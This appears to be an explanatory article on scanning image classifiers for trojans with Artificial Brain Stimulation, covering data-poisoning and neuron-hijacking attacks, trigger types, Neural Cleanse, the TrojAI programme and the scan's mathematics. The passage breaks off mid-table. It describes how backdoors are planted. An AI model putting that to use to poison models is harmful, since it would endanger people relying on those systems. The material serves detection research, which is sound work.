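# Neuron stimulation scanning for trojaned image classifiers

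## Trojaned image classifiers and the task of scanning them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "airplane". A trojaned classifier works normally unless the picture contains a secret mark or alteration, called the trigger, which makes it return a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. The hidden behaviour is called a trojan or, in much of the literature, a backdoor, and a model without one is called clean. Neuron stimulation scanning is a family of methods for checking whether a classifier contains a trojan without having seen the trigger. The person scanning forces single neurons inside the model to unusual values, notes which label's score rises, and tries to reconstruct a trigger from the neurons that stand out. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main method, Artificial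 Brain Stimulation. It is named after electrical brain stimulation, a technique dating from the nineteenth century in which experimenters apply current to selected neurons in a living brain and observe the response.

Training a large classifier can take weeks on many processors, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a malicious trainer can return a network that performs excellently on the customer's test pictures but misbehaves on pictures the trainer selects. Ordinary testing cannot expose this, because the customer's test pictures do not contain the trigger. Inspecting the model does not help much either, because it consists of millions of numbers with no evident meaning. The threat remains largely hypothetical outside the laboratory. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues,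 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, describes running detectors on models from public repositories without finding any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

### From pixels to a label

A colour picture reaches the classifier as a block of numbers, one for the red, green and blue intensity of every pixel. A traffic-sign picture of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore 3,072 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron in this sense is a small calculation: it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. For a neuron with two inputs, *a* and *b*, the output is

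relu(*w*₁·*a* + *w*₂·*b* + bias), where relu(*z*) is *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise.

That last step is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Its output is the neuron's activation, which neurons in the next layer take as one of their inputs. A ReLU activation can be zero or any positive number.

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture. The result is a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel, that shows where a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge at some angle or, in deeper layers, something closer to a wheel or a wing. A layer of width *w*, height *h* and depth *k* holds *w*·*h*·*k* activations in *k* feature maps. Researchers often count a whole feature map as one neuron, so the size of a "neuron" varies between methods.

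The final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts all the weights and biases so that the classifier's labels match, as closely as possible, the labels people gave to a large set of example pictures. Anyone who controls the examples therefore has considerable control over the weights. A trojan only needs to raise the target label's logit above all the others when the trigger is present.

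### Planting the trojan

The most common way to trojan a classifier is data poisoning, which Gu and colleagues introduced. The attacker chooses a target label and a trigger, stamps the trigger on some training pictures, relabels them with the target label, and trains the model as usual on the mixture. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives two tests of success. The trojaned model must be about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary pictures. It must also have a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered pictures from all other labels that the model assigns to the target label.

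Both conditions are easy to meet. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned four classifiers with a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about one per cent of the picture. Stamped pictures made up 10 to 20 per cent of the training data. Their traffic-sign model, which distinguishes 43 signs, assigned the target label to 97.4 per cent of stamped pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 96.5 per cent, against 96.8 for a clean model with the same training configuration. The largest drop in accuracy among the four was 2.6 percentage points, in a face recogniser. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that needed only about 50 poisoned images per model.

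ABS assumes that poisoning also leaves a trace inside the network. The poisoned training set usually contains the same picture twice, once unaltered with its true label and once stamped with the trigger and given the target label. Only the trigger distinguishes the two copies, so training makes it a very strong feature of the target label. Liu and colleagues argue that one inner neuron, or a set of them, will most likely come to represent that feature. They call these compromised neurons. When their activations fall within a certain range, the model outputs the target label almost regardless of what else the picture contains. This argument about what training tends to do is not a proof, and they describe their method as heuristic.

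*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes another attack, neuron hijacking. The attacker chooses neurons in a finished model and retrains the model around them, without the original training data. This attack also made single neurons a natural place to look for a trojan. Five of the six people who wrote the ABS paper had also worked on the hijacking paper.

### What a trigger can look like

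The simplest trigger is a patch, a fixed group of pixels such as a coloured square that replaces whatever was there before. Wang and colleagues write the stamping as a formula that most later work has kept. If *x* is a pixel of the original picture, Δ the trigger's colour at that point and *m* a number between 0 and 1, the stamped pixel is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ.

The values of *m* across the picture form the mask. Where *m* is 1, the trigger completely covers the picture, and where *m* is 0, the picture is unchanged. For a patch trigger, the mask is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else.

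A perturbation trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker adds across the picture without covering any part of it. The pattern may be the same every time, or it may come from an adversarial example, which is a picture altered by small calculated amounts so that a model misclassifies it. According to Liu and colleagues, poisoning with patterns from adversarial examples is stealthier and has a higher success rate than poisoning with a fixed pattern.

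Image filters are another kind of trigger. Liu and colleagues used two from Instagram: Nashville, which makes a photograph yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which turns it into high-contrast black and white with a bluish tint. A filter alters dark and bright pixels by different amounts, so the pixel changes vary from picture to picture. Its effect on the features inside the network stays constant, which is why it is called a feature-space trigger. Filters plant trojans as well as patches do. The filter-trojaned models in the ABS paper reached a 99 per cent attack success rate with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

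Adversarial examples resemble trojans in their effect on a model's output. A trojan requires tampering with the model, and its trigger works on many pictures, whereas an adversarial alteration needs no tampering and typically works only on the picture it was calculated for. However, researchers have found adversarial patterns that fool clean models on a wide range of pictures, so a scanner that reports any small pattern with a broad effect will raise false alarms.

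### What the scanner has, and what it takes for granted

A defender scanning a model is in a much weaker position than the attacker. The ABS paper assumes that the attacker has full access to the training process and the model's implementation. The defender receives the finished model, including its weights, and at least one clean picture for each label. She has no training data or example of the trigger, and she does not know whether a trigger exists. Assuming one picture per label matches how people often publish models, with a single test image for each label and nothing more.

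This rules out several other defences. Some look for poisoned pictures in the training set, which the defender here does not have. Others, such as STRIP, test each incoming picture for a trigger while the model is in use, but Liu and colleagues object that these assume the model is already known to be trojaned. A scan has to determine whether a model is trojaned before it is deployed, using only the model itself.

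For ABS, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker is fairly predictable. They assume that each target label has exactly one trigger, which has a high probability of making the model assign that label to a picture of any other label. They also assume that the trojaned model has no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, and that raising a single neuron's activation is enough to reveal the trojan. ABS does not cover attacks that need several triggers in combination. It also mostly excludes triggers meant to flip only one label's pictures (the victim label), although Liu and colleagues report some potential against these under further assumptions.

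The scan relies mainly on the assumption that the trigger works on every image. If it does, any clean image is an equally good starting point, and one per label is enough. If an attacker designs the trigger to work only on stop signs, it has little effect on images of other signs, and much of the evidence disappears.

### Neural Cleanse, and the case for looking inside

When ABS appeared, the leading way to scan a model was Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues had published earlier in 2019. It uses the inside of the network only to calculate gradients, and searches among possible patches. For each label, an optimiser adjusts a mask and a colour pattern to reduce both the model's error in assigning stamped pictures to that label and the total size of the mask. The aim is to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign more than 99 per cent of the available clean pictures to the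 label. In a clean model such a patch has to be large, since it must overpower everything else in the picture. In a trojaned model the attacker's trigger already has this effect for the target label, so the smallest patch should be no larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues then measure how far each label's patch size is from the median, divide that by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, suitably scaled), and flag any label whose patch is smaller than the median by more than two such units. All six of their trojaned models scored above 3 on this index, and the matching clean models all scored below 2.

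Neural Cleanse can miss a trigger because many other patterns can also push a picture towards a label. Liu and colleagues trojaned a ten-label classifier to label pictures with a yellow rectangle "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60 per cent chance of recovering something close to the rectangle and a 40 per cent chance of producing what looked like a wing. A wing is a legitimate reason to label a picture "airplane", and its size need not stand out from the patches for other labels. The search also needs many pictures to constrain it. Among models whose triggers covered 6 per cent of the picture, Neural Cleanse detected about 67 per cent with all 50,000 training images, but only 20 per cent with ten images. These measurements come from a competitor, but the difficulty they illustrate follows from the method's design.

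Trigger size is also a problem. An attacker has little reason to keep a trigger small, because nobody sees it until the attack begins, and a trigger that is an image filter has no patch to find. The search is slow too, because it repeats for every label. It takes 5.2 hours for a face recogniser with 1,283 labels and, without a shortcut, up to 17 days for the largest models in the paper.

Wang and colleagues considered searching the network's internal activations for anomalies but set the idea aside as "notoriously hard". ABS uses this approach. It first looks for a compromised neuron, so that if one exists, the search for a trigger can target that neuron and a particular range of activation. This should steer the optimiser away from features such as wings. It should also work regardless of the trigger's size and make filters detectable, since they too must act through neurons.

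### The TrojAI programme

A fair test of such claims needs many models, trojaned by someone other than the scanner's inventor. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI in February 2019 and began it in 2020. In each round, the test team, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained a new collection of models, about half of them trojaned. The team published some of the models, labelled as clean or trojaned, and kept the rest secret. Research groups submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which ran on the secret models without internet access. The main score became the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing,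 and 1 is perfect.

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes the tool for producing such models in bulk. Users can set the kind of poisoning, the network design and the number of models to train. The early rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto road scenes. According to *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), the public parts of the first three rounds contained 1,000, 1,104 and 1,008 models. The programme had produced 19,264 models by its end, including language models and game-playing agents.

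Triggers in the image rounds were coloured polygons or Instagram-style filters, and many violated the assumptions behind ABS. A model could have up to four triggers. Some worked only on one victim label, in one part of the picture or in one colour. To make a trigger depend on the victim label, the test team often stamped the same polygon on pictures with other labels and left those labels unchanged.

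The final report, dated January 2026, sorts the successful detectors into two broad strategies, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's weights, without running the model on any images, and trains a second, much smaller classifier to tell trojaned models from clean ones. This is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar ones, but it becomes less effective as models grow and the trojan's statistical trace fades. Trigger inversion, the report's name for reconstructing a trigger, takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds", especially as models became larger. Unlike weight analysis, which gives only a probability, it also produces the trigger itself as evidence.

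That verdict needs some qualification for image classifiers. In the September 2022 round, a simple linear classifier working on the raw weights reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99, while the report lists 0.86 for trigger inversion. This is probably because later rounds often began from publicly available pre-trained networks, so trojaned and clean models started from the same weights and small differences were easy to spot. The praise for trigger inversion is also not specific to neuron stimulation, since the report's category includes searches over pictures, as in Neural Cleanse, and over the network's internal representations. Reese and colleagues say that neuron-based methods locate the mechanism of an attack more precisely, but require heavy computation in large models with many neurons.

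## Finding neurons that can force one output label

ABS has to find compromised neurons, whose activation within some range forces the target label on nearly any picture, without using any triggered pictures. It runs the model on a clean picture, replaces one neuron's activation with a different number, and recomputes the logits from that point on. It repeats this with many numbers and many neurons, and keeps as candidates the neurons that strongly raise one label's logit on every available picture. ABS then tries to build a trigger from each candidate to determine whether any of them carries a trojan.

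### Why a single neuron might give the trojan away

The argument starts from the premise that a model can reduce its errors on the paired copies in a poisoned training set only by responding to the trigger. This is hard to dispute when an attack has succeeded, because a model that assigns 99 per cent of stamped pictures to the target label must respond strongly to the trigger somewhere.

The method also assumes that this response is concentrated in one neuron or a small set of neurons. This is true of neuron hijacking because the attacker designs the trigger to drive chosen neurons to exceptionally high activations. In data poisoning, the attacker doesn't choose any neurons, and training could just as well spread the response over hundreds. Liu and colleagues argue only that a concentrated response is likely, but they offer some evidence. They built triggers from the ten top-ranked neurons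 in each trojaned model. On average, between two and eight of the ten, depending on the network and dataset, gave triggers about as effective as the best one, so several single neurons in those models each led to the trojan. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) doubt that this is common in practice.

The last premise explains why the scan can start from almost any clean picture. If every possible picture is a point in a very large space, the pictures that a clean model labels "car" form scattered local regions, since a picture's near neighbours usually share its label. In a trojaned model, the region for the target label also includes every picture that carries the trigger, whatever else it shows. Any picture can carry the trigger, so this region extends across the whole space. Liu and colleagues call this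 the persistence property.

They illustrate it with two neurons in the same layer, α and β, and plot the target label's output as a height above the plane of their activations. In the clean model, the plot shows a hill, so only certain combinations of α and β produce the label. In the trojaned model, there is a sharp ridge where α is about 70, and it runs the full length of the β axis. If a clean picture gives an α of 20 and a β of 0, raising α while holding β at 0 crosses the ridge at about 70. Raising α crosses the same ridge for a picture with a different β.

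This argument has a gap because the attack makes the trigger work on pictures, whereas ABS changes one activation inside the network and leaves the rest of the layer at its clean values. Stamping a real trigger on a picture would usually change many activations in the layer at once, so ABS may be testing a combination that no picture ever produces. Nothing in the training data guarantees that the ridge extends that far. It will if α produces most of the effect by itself, so the persistence argument depends on the premise about single neurons. More pictures also seem to help in practice. Yingqi Liu, the first author of the ABS paper, released the code with ten sample pictures for a ten-label dataset and a second file of fifty, and noted that the larger set can make the results more stable.

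### The neuron stimulation function

For each neuron α, label *i* and clean picture, ABS analyzes the function *Z*ᵢ(*x*), which gives the logit of label *i* when α has activation *x* and every other neuron in α's layer keeps its value from that picture. Liu and colleagues call this the neuron stimulation function (NSF). Once the values in α's layer are set, neurons in earlier layers have no further effect, because they influence the output only through that layer.

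In a ReLU network the exact shape of an NSF follows from the weights. Suppose α's layer contains one other neuron, β, with the observed activation *v*, and the next layer contains two neurons, γ and θ. Writing *w*(α,γ) for the weight from α to γ, and *b*(γ) for γ's bias, their activations are

γ(*x*) = relu(*w*(α,γ)·*x* + *w*(β,γ)·*v* + *b*(γ))

θ(*x*) = relu(*w*(α,θ)·*x* + *w*(β,θ)·*v* + *b*(θ)).

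Only *x* varies. If *w*(α,γ) is positive, γ stays at zero until *x* reaches

*x*₁ = −(*w*(β,γ)·*v* + *b*(γ)) / *w*(α,γ),

and from there it rises in a straight line. The point *x*₁, where the graph bends, is a turn point. The neuron θ has a turn point of its own, *x*₂. Suppose that *x*₂ is the larger of the two.

Now take a neuron κ one layer further on. Its activation is

κ(*x*) = relu(*w*(γ,κ)·γ(*x*) + *w*(θ,κ)·θ(*x*) + *b*(κ)).

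Below *x*₁ both inputs to κ are zero, so κ is constant. Between *x*₁ and *x*₂ only γ is active, and the sum inside the brackets is a straight line with slope *w*(γ,κ)·*w*(α,γ). Above *x*₂ θ also contributes, which changes the slope. If the line crosses zero, the outer relu sets its negative part to zero, which creates a new turn point at the crossing. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives the logits, which are weighted sums with no relu applied.

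An NSF is therefore a chain of straight segments. It has no jumps, because relu is continuous and so is any sum of continuous functions. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to convolutional layers, which they rewrite as ordinary layers with many zero weights, and to the layers in residual networks (ResNets) that add two sets of activations together. They also treat a pooling layer, which summarises small blocks of a feature map, as a convolution with fixed weights. This is correct for average pooling but not for max pooling. An NSF is still a chain of straight segments with max pooling, because the largest of several continuous chains is another such chain, with extra turn points where one input overtakes another.

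The method depends on neurons that respond in this gradual way. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ABS gives many false positives on networks whose neurons emit all-or-nothing pulses, and attributes this to the lack of ReLU turn points.

Computing an NSF exactly requires finding all its turn points. With *N* neurons per layer, the first layer above α can introduce *N* turn points, which divide the range of *x* into about *N* stretches. Each neuron in the next layer can add a turn point within each stretch, making about *N*² in total. After *k* layers, the worst case is O(*N*ᵏ) turn points. With 100 neurons per layer and four layers, that is 100 million turn points for one neuron and one picture. Real networks have far fewer, according to Liu and colleagues, but their exact version still took hours to scan a complex model such as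 a ResNet.

### A peak that two samples miss

A small example shows how an NSF can hide a trojan. Suppose that the layer above the stimulated neuron contains two neurons,

*g* = relu(*x* − 3) and *h* = relu(*x* − 5),

and that the model has two labels with the logits

target = 0.5 + 2*g* − 3*h*

other = 2 − 0.5*g* + 0.5*h*.

On the clean picture the neuron's activation is 1.

| Activation *x* | *g* | *h* | Target logit | Other logit | Label returned |
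|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (observed) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | other |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | other |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | target |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | other |
| 17 | 14 | 12 | −7.5 | 1 | other |

The turn points are at *x* = 3 and *x* = 5. Neither logit changes until *x* reaches 3. Between 3 and 5, the neuron *g* raises the target logit by 2 for each unit of *x* and lowers the other logit by 0.5. After 5, the neuron *h* switches on and outweighs *g*, so the target logit falls by 1 per unit while the other logit stays at 1. The model therefore outputs the target label only when *x* is between 3.6 and 8.5. A neuron forces a label "within some range" in this way when one neuron above it switches on early and pushes the label's logit up, and another switches on later and pulls it down.

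Someone who tested only the values 1 and 9 would get a target logit of 0.5 both times and conclude that the neuron has no effect on that label.

### Sampling instead of solving

In practice, ABS avoids the layer-by-layer algebra by setting the neuron to a chosen value, running the layers above it, recording the logits, and repeating with other values. This works because an NSF is continuous, so nearby neuron values give nearby logits, although a narrow enough peak can still fall between two samples. Liu and colleagues had to choose the range of values to sample and the spacing between them.

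ABS samples activations in both directions from the value observed on the clean picture. A ReLU activation cannot be negative, so ABS checks a fixed number of evenly spaced samples between that value and zero. Activations have no upper limit, but every NSF is a straight line beyond its last turn point. ABS therefore samples upwards until the slopes of all the labels' NSFs stay constant over several consecutive samples. It then increases the step size exponentially to check that the slopes remain constant, and stops if they do.

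In the example, samples at 5, 9, 13 and 17 give target logits of 4.5, 0.5, −3.5 and −7.5, a steady fall of 1 per unit. Wider steps to 25 and 41 give −15.5 and −31.5, which are on the same line, so sampling can end. The steps are widened because the logit may change again after a flat stretch. Samples at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all give 0.5, and a scan that stopped there would miss the peak. If the next step is doubled to one unit, it reaches 3.5, where the target logit has risen to 1.5. This check is still not a proof, because a bend can come after any number of straight samples or lie entirely inside one of the wide steps.

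ABS decides how densely to sample by checking three consecutive samples at a time. If the three points on any label's NSF do not lie on a straight line, there must be a turn point between them, so ABS takes more samples in that interval. Suppose the first samples in the example fall at 1, 9 and 17, with target logits of 0.5, 0.5 and −7.5. These points are not in line, and a new sample at 5, halfway between the first two, finds the peak logit of 4.5. ABS allows small differences in slope, because a test for perfectly straight lines would require many more runs for little gain.

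Three points can also line up by accident. If the samples of the target logit fell at 1, 2 and 9, all three would equal 0.5 and ABS would miss the peak. To guard against this, ABS samples different labels at different values of *x*, a constant distance apart. All the logits depend on the same neurons above α, so a bend in one label's NSF usually comes with a bend in the others at the same activation. With an offset of half a unit, the samples for the other label fall at 1.5, 2.5 and 9.5 and equal 2, 2 and 1. These are not in line, so ABS takes more samples in the interval for both labels and finds the target's peak. In a network this simple, the other label would have revealed the bend even without an offset. The offset is more useful when a peak is narrow enough to fall between evenly spaced samples, because the shifted samples may still land inside it.

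Sampling avoids the exponential computation needed for a single NSF, but there are still many NSFs to sample. Guo and colleagues point out that the work grows in proportion to the total number of neurons. A convolutional layer of 32 by 32 positions and 64 feature maps has 65,536 neurons if each activation counts as one. With ten pictures and only five samples per neuron, that layer alone needs more than three million partial runs of the network. Counting each feature map as one neuron, and setting all its positions to *x* together, reduces the 65,536 neurons to 64. The NSF is still made of straight segments, because every input to the next layer is a constant plus a multiple of *x*. However, a trojan that depends on one position in a map may look different when every position is raised at once.

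A scanner can also save computation by skipping layers. Qiu and colleagues, who reproduced ABS from the released code, describe computing NSFs only for neurons in chosen layers because testing every neuron could take a lot of computation. A trigger has to affect every layer between the image and the output, so the scanner may still find the trojan in the layers it tests, but the neuron that shows it most clearly may be in a skipped layer.

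### Ranking the neurons

Many clean neurons can also raise a label's logit. A neuron that responds to wings should raise the "airplane" logit, and a scanner that picked the neurons with the highest peaks would select many clean neurons like this one. Liu and colleagues rank neurons in a way that discards two common kinds of clean neuron.

The scan first computes each label's elevation, which is the peak of its NSF minus the model's logit for the unaltered picture. In the example above, the target label's elevation is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4. The other label's logit never rises above its original 2, so its elevation is 0.

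ABS computes the elevation of each label on every available picture, except pictures that already belong to that label, and keeps the smallest value. It then sorts the labels by these minimum elevations and subtracts the second largest from the largest. The result is the neuron's score:

lift(*n*, *i*) = the minimum, over pictures not labelled *i*, of the elevation of label *i* by neuron *n*

score(*n*) = the largest lift − the second-largest lift.

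The invented numbers below show the effect on four neurons in a model with three labels, "airplane", "car" and "deer", and one picture of each. For each neuron, the elevations are for the label it raises most, on the two pictures without that label.

| Neuron | Label raised most | Elevation on the two pictures | Lift | Second-largest lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | airplane | 9 and 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
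| Clean, works on some pictures | airplane | 14 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean, shared by two labels | airplane | 12 and 10 | 10 | 9 (car) | 1 |
| Clean, responds to antlers | deer | 7 and 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

If neurons were ranked by their largest lift on any single picture, the neuron that works on only some pictures would come first, with 14. Taking the minimum over pictures reduces its score to 1. The persistence argument justifies this step, since a trigger that works on any picture should leave a neuron that works on any picture, whereas a clean neuron may depend on what the picture already contains. The neuron shared by two labels now leads with a lift of 10, ahead of the compromised neuron's 8. But it raises "car" almost as much as "airplane", so subtracting the second-largest lift reduces its score to 1 and puts the compromised neuron first.

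The antler neuron passes both steps. It raises the same label on every picture, and its score of 5 ranks it second. The ranking cannot remove a strong feature that belongs to a single label, so ABS then builds a trigger from each of the highest-ranked neurons.

Liu and colleagues give a real example of a neuron shared between labels, from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. A clean neuron and a compromised one both raised label 0, but the clean neuron also raised label 7 by a similar amount. They suggest that the clean neuron represents a feature common to the two labels. In the dataset's usual numbering these are "airplane" and "horse", which have little visibly in common, so the explanation is a guess, but the subtraction works even if it is wrong.

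Both steps can also discard a compromised neuron. A single unresponsive picture is enough to give a neuron a low lift, and if a trigger works only on a particular victim label, pictures with other labels may well be unresponsive. Subtracting the second-largest lift penalises a compromised neuron whose target label closely resembles another label. On a traffic-sign model, for example, a neuron that raises the output for one speed limit might also raise the output for the next one.

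The ranking procedure is also looser than the description of what it looks for. Liu and colleagues describe a candidate as a neuron that raises one label above the others when its activation falls in a specific range. The published algorithm takes the highest point of each NSF separately, so the peak may be at an activation of 5 for one image and 50 for another. It also doesn't check that the label has the highest logit at the peak, because it compares only how much each logit rises. Lowering the logits of all the other labels therefore doesn't improve a neuron's rank.

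ABS then keeps the ten highest-ranked neurons, usually out of many thousands. A model may contain several compromised neurons and ABS needs only one, so this cut-off is less strict than it looks, but it can still fail. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a trojaned model from the first TrojAI round in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th. ABS tried to build triggers from the top ten and did not recover the real trigger. Yingqi Liu, a joint first author of this paper, also helped develop ABS. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the uncertainty in selecting neurons only once, before the search begins. Their own scanner searches by label and keeps revising which label to work on as the search goes on.

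### How far an activation may be raised

The stopping rule ends the sampling when the NSFs stop bending, which leaves open whether any picture could produce such an activation.

Beyond the last turn point, each logit is a straight line in *x*, so the label with the largest slope eventually has the highest logit. These final slopes are the same for every picture. When *x* is very large, a neuron in the next layer is active if its weight from α is positive and inactive if that weight is negative, because the picture's contribution stays fixed as *x* grows. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits. Raising almost any neuron in a clean ReLU network far enough will therefore force one label on every picture, which is the behaviour that is supposed to reveal a trojan. The exceptions are neurons whose effect disappears before the output or leaves two labels tied for the largest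 slope.

Elevation becomes arbitrary in the same way. If the weight −3 in the earlier example were −1, the target logit would keep rising by 1 per unit after 5 instead of falling. Its elevation would be 4 if sampling stopped at 5 and 104 if it stopped at 105. Because the logit has no peak, the neuron's rank depends on where the scanner stops sampling.

One remedy is to stay within the range of activations that pictures really produce. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a trojaned model that reads handwritten digits. A clean neuron and a compromised neuron had similar NSFs, so both became candidates. Across all the pictures, including poisoned ones, the clean neuron's activation reached at most 1.8, which was far below its NSF's peak and had no elevating effect. A poisoned picture raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

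A defender cannot repeat this comparison because she has no poisoned pictures. If she uses the highest activation on her clean pictures as the limit, the scan may miss the trojan. In the ridge example, α was 20 on a clean picture and reached 70 only when the trigger was present. The limit has to be above the clean range, but neither the training argument nor the algebra determines how far above.

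The ABS paper sets no numerical limit on activation, stating that the upper bound is unknown. The instructions that Liu published with the code don't mention a limit either, although they direct users to a configuration file for the scanner's settings. trojanvision's *model_inspection*, the documentation of a separate reimplementation, lists defaults of 5 for a setting called n_samples, 8 for one called samp_k, and 20 for the number of top neurons kept, where the original kept ten. The first two names suggest five activation levels per neuron, spread over a range that depends on the factor 8. The documentation doesn't define either setting or explain the values, so they are a programmer's choice and aren't evidence of where stimulation stops being informative.

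Someone running the scan can at least check how much the result depends on the limit by repeating the ranking with the limit halved and doubled. A neuron that scores highly only at the larger limit may do so because of the straight tail of its NSF. A neuron is a better candidate if the logit peaks just above the clean range and then falls, though there might still be no image that produces this peak if the neuron's activation cannot change without its neighbours' activations changing too.

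## Reconstructing a trigger from a suspect neuron

A high-ranking neuron is weak evidence of a trojan, because there may be no image that produces the activation set during stimulation. ABS therefore searches for a patch that raises the neuron's activation. If the patch also makes the model classify other images as the target label, ABS treats it as a reconstructed trigger.

### Activations that no picture can produce

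The main obstacle is what Liu and colleagues call "confounding". Several neurons respond to the same part of the picture, so any change to the picture that moves one neuron's activation also moves the others.

Suppose that two neurons in a layer, α and β, both respond to the brightness *p* of one pixel, which ranges from 0 to 1:

α = 10*p*, β = 15*p*, target logit = α − β.

If the pixel is black, both activations are zero. Stimulating α to 10 while holding β at 0 raises the target logit by 10, which makes α look like a strong candidate, but in a real image α reaches 10 only when *p* = 1, which also raises β to 15 and lowers the target logit to −5. Now suppose that poisoned training has connected α to a second pixel, *q*, which has no effect on β, so that α = 10*p* + 10*q*. Setting *q* to 1 raises α to 10 and leaves β at 0, so the target logit rises by the full 10 and *q* works as a trigger.

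Liu and colleagues expect clean neurons in a well-trained model to be heavily confounded, and compromised neurons to be much less so, because the trigger works regardless of what else the picture contains. They illustrate this with the pair of similar neurons in the digit-reading model. Because real inputs never raised the clean neuron's activation above 1.8, they conclude that the peak of its NSF did not come from training and probably cannot be reached.

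This is weaker evidence of confounding than it appears, because 1.8 is the highest activation among the pictures in a dataset, and an optimiser can produce pictures unlike any of those. The example also leaves out the activations of the other neurons in the layer. The clean neuron may be confounded, or it may respond to a pattern that handwritten digits don't contain. Trying to build a suitable picture is the way to find out.

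### What the search minimises

ABS represents a patch by a colour pattern Δ and a mask *m*, and stamps it on a picture *x* with the formula from Neural Cleanse:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ.

Tao (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, notes that most trigger searches build on Neural Cleanse in this way. The difference lies in the goal. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that produces a label, and ABS looks for one that excites a neuron. Write *a*ⱼ(*x*) for the activation of neuron *j* on picture *x*, and let *n* be the candidate. The search uses two quantities,

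*f*₁ = *a*ₙ(*x*′)

*f*₂ = the sum, over all other neurons *j* in the layer, of *a*ⱼ(*x*′) − *a*ⱼ(*x*),

and tries to make the following cost as low as possible:

cost = *w*₁·*f*₂ − *w*₂·*f*₁ + *w*₃·sum(*m*).

If sum(*m*) exceeds a chosen size limit, ABS adds a further penalty, *w*_large·sum(*m*). For image filters, it uses a different stamping formula and a term for the similarity between the original and filtered images.

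The *f*₁ term has a minus sign, so raising the candidate's activation lowers the cost. The *f*₂ term is there to keep the rest of the layer at the values it had during stimulation. Without it, the optimiser could find a pattern that excites the candidate along with hundreds of its neighbours, a situation the NSF doesn't describe. The *w*₃ term keeps the patch small. A mask of 1 everywhere would replace the whole picture with the pattern, and any good classifier will label a full picture of an airplane "airplane". A large gain in activation could still outweigh the *w*₃ term, so the penalty above the limit acts as a nearly hard cap on the patch's size.

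The printed algorithm differs from this description in two ways. Liu and colleagues say that they minimise the changes in the other neurons' activations, but *f*₂ adds up signed differences, so a rise of 5 in one neighbour cancels a fall of 5 in another. Because the activations on the unaltered picture are constants, the optimiser is minimising the total activation of the rest of the layer, and would ideally silence every neighbour. A patch that did this might flip the label by erasing the evidence for the correct one. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) point out that a reconstructed patch can flip a clean model's prediction this way, by neutralising the original label's features instead of adding the target's. Squaring each difference, or taking its absolute value, would match the stated aim better.

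The *f*₁ term has a similar problem. Its stated goal is to bring the candidate into the activation range where its NSF peaks, but as printed, *f*₁ improves with any increase in activation. In the earlier two-label example, the model returned the target label only for activations between 3.6 and 8.5. A patch that pushed the activation to 12 would score better on *f*₁, but the model would no longer return the target label. Stimulation supplies the neuron and the suspected label, but the printed loss doesn't use the peak's position.

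### One step of the search

The search usually starts with a pattern identical to the picture and a random mask. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the cost changes with each pattern value and each mask value. It then moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the cost:

Δ ← Δ − *r*·∂cost/∂Δ

*m* ← *m* − *r*·∂cost/∂*m*,

where *r* is the learning rate. Let *g* be the rate at which *w*₁·*f*₂ − *w*₂·*f*₁ changes with the stamped pixel *x*′. The stamping formula then gives

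∂cost/∂Δ = *m*·*g*

∂cost/∂*m* = (Δ − *x*)·*g* + *w*₃.

The pattern can therefore change only where the mask is above zero. The neurons affect the mask's updates only where the pattern differs from the picture, so the first update depends only on the penalty for the mask's size.

The table shows a later step for three pixels, using invented numbers. Each pixel has a picture value of 0.2, a pattern value of 0.6 and a mask value of 0.5, so its stamped value is 0.5·0.2 + 0.5·0.6 = 0.4. The weights are *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₃ = 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1.

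| Pixel | Rise in candidate per unit of *x*′ | Rise in rest of layer per unit of *x*′ | *g* | New pattern | New mask | New stamped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
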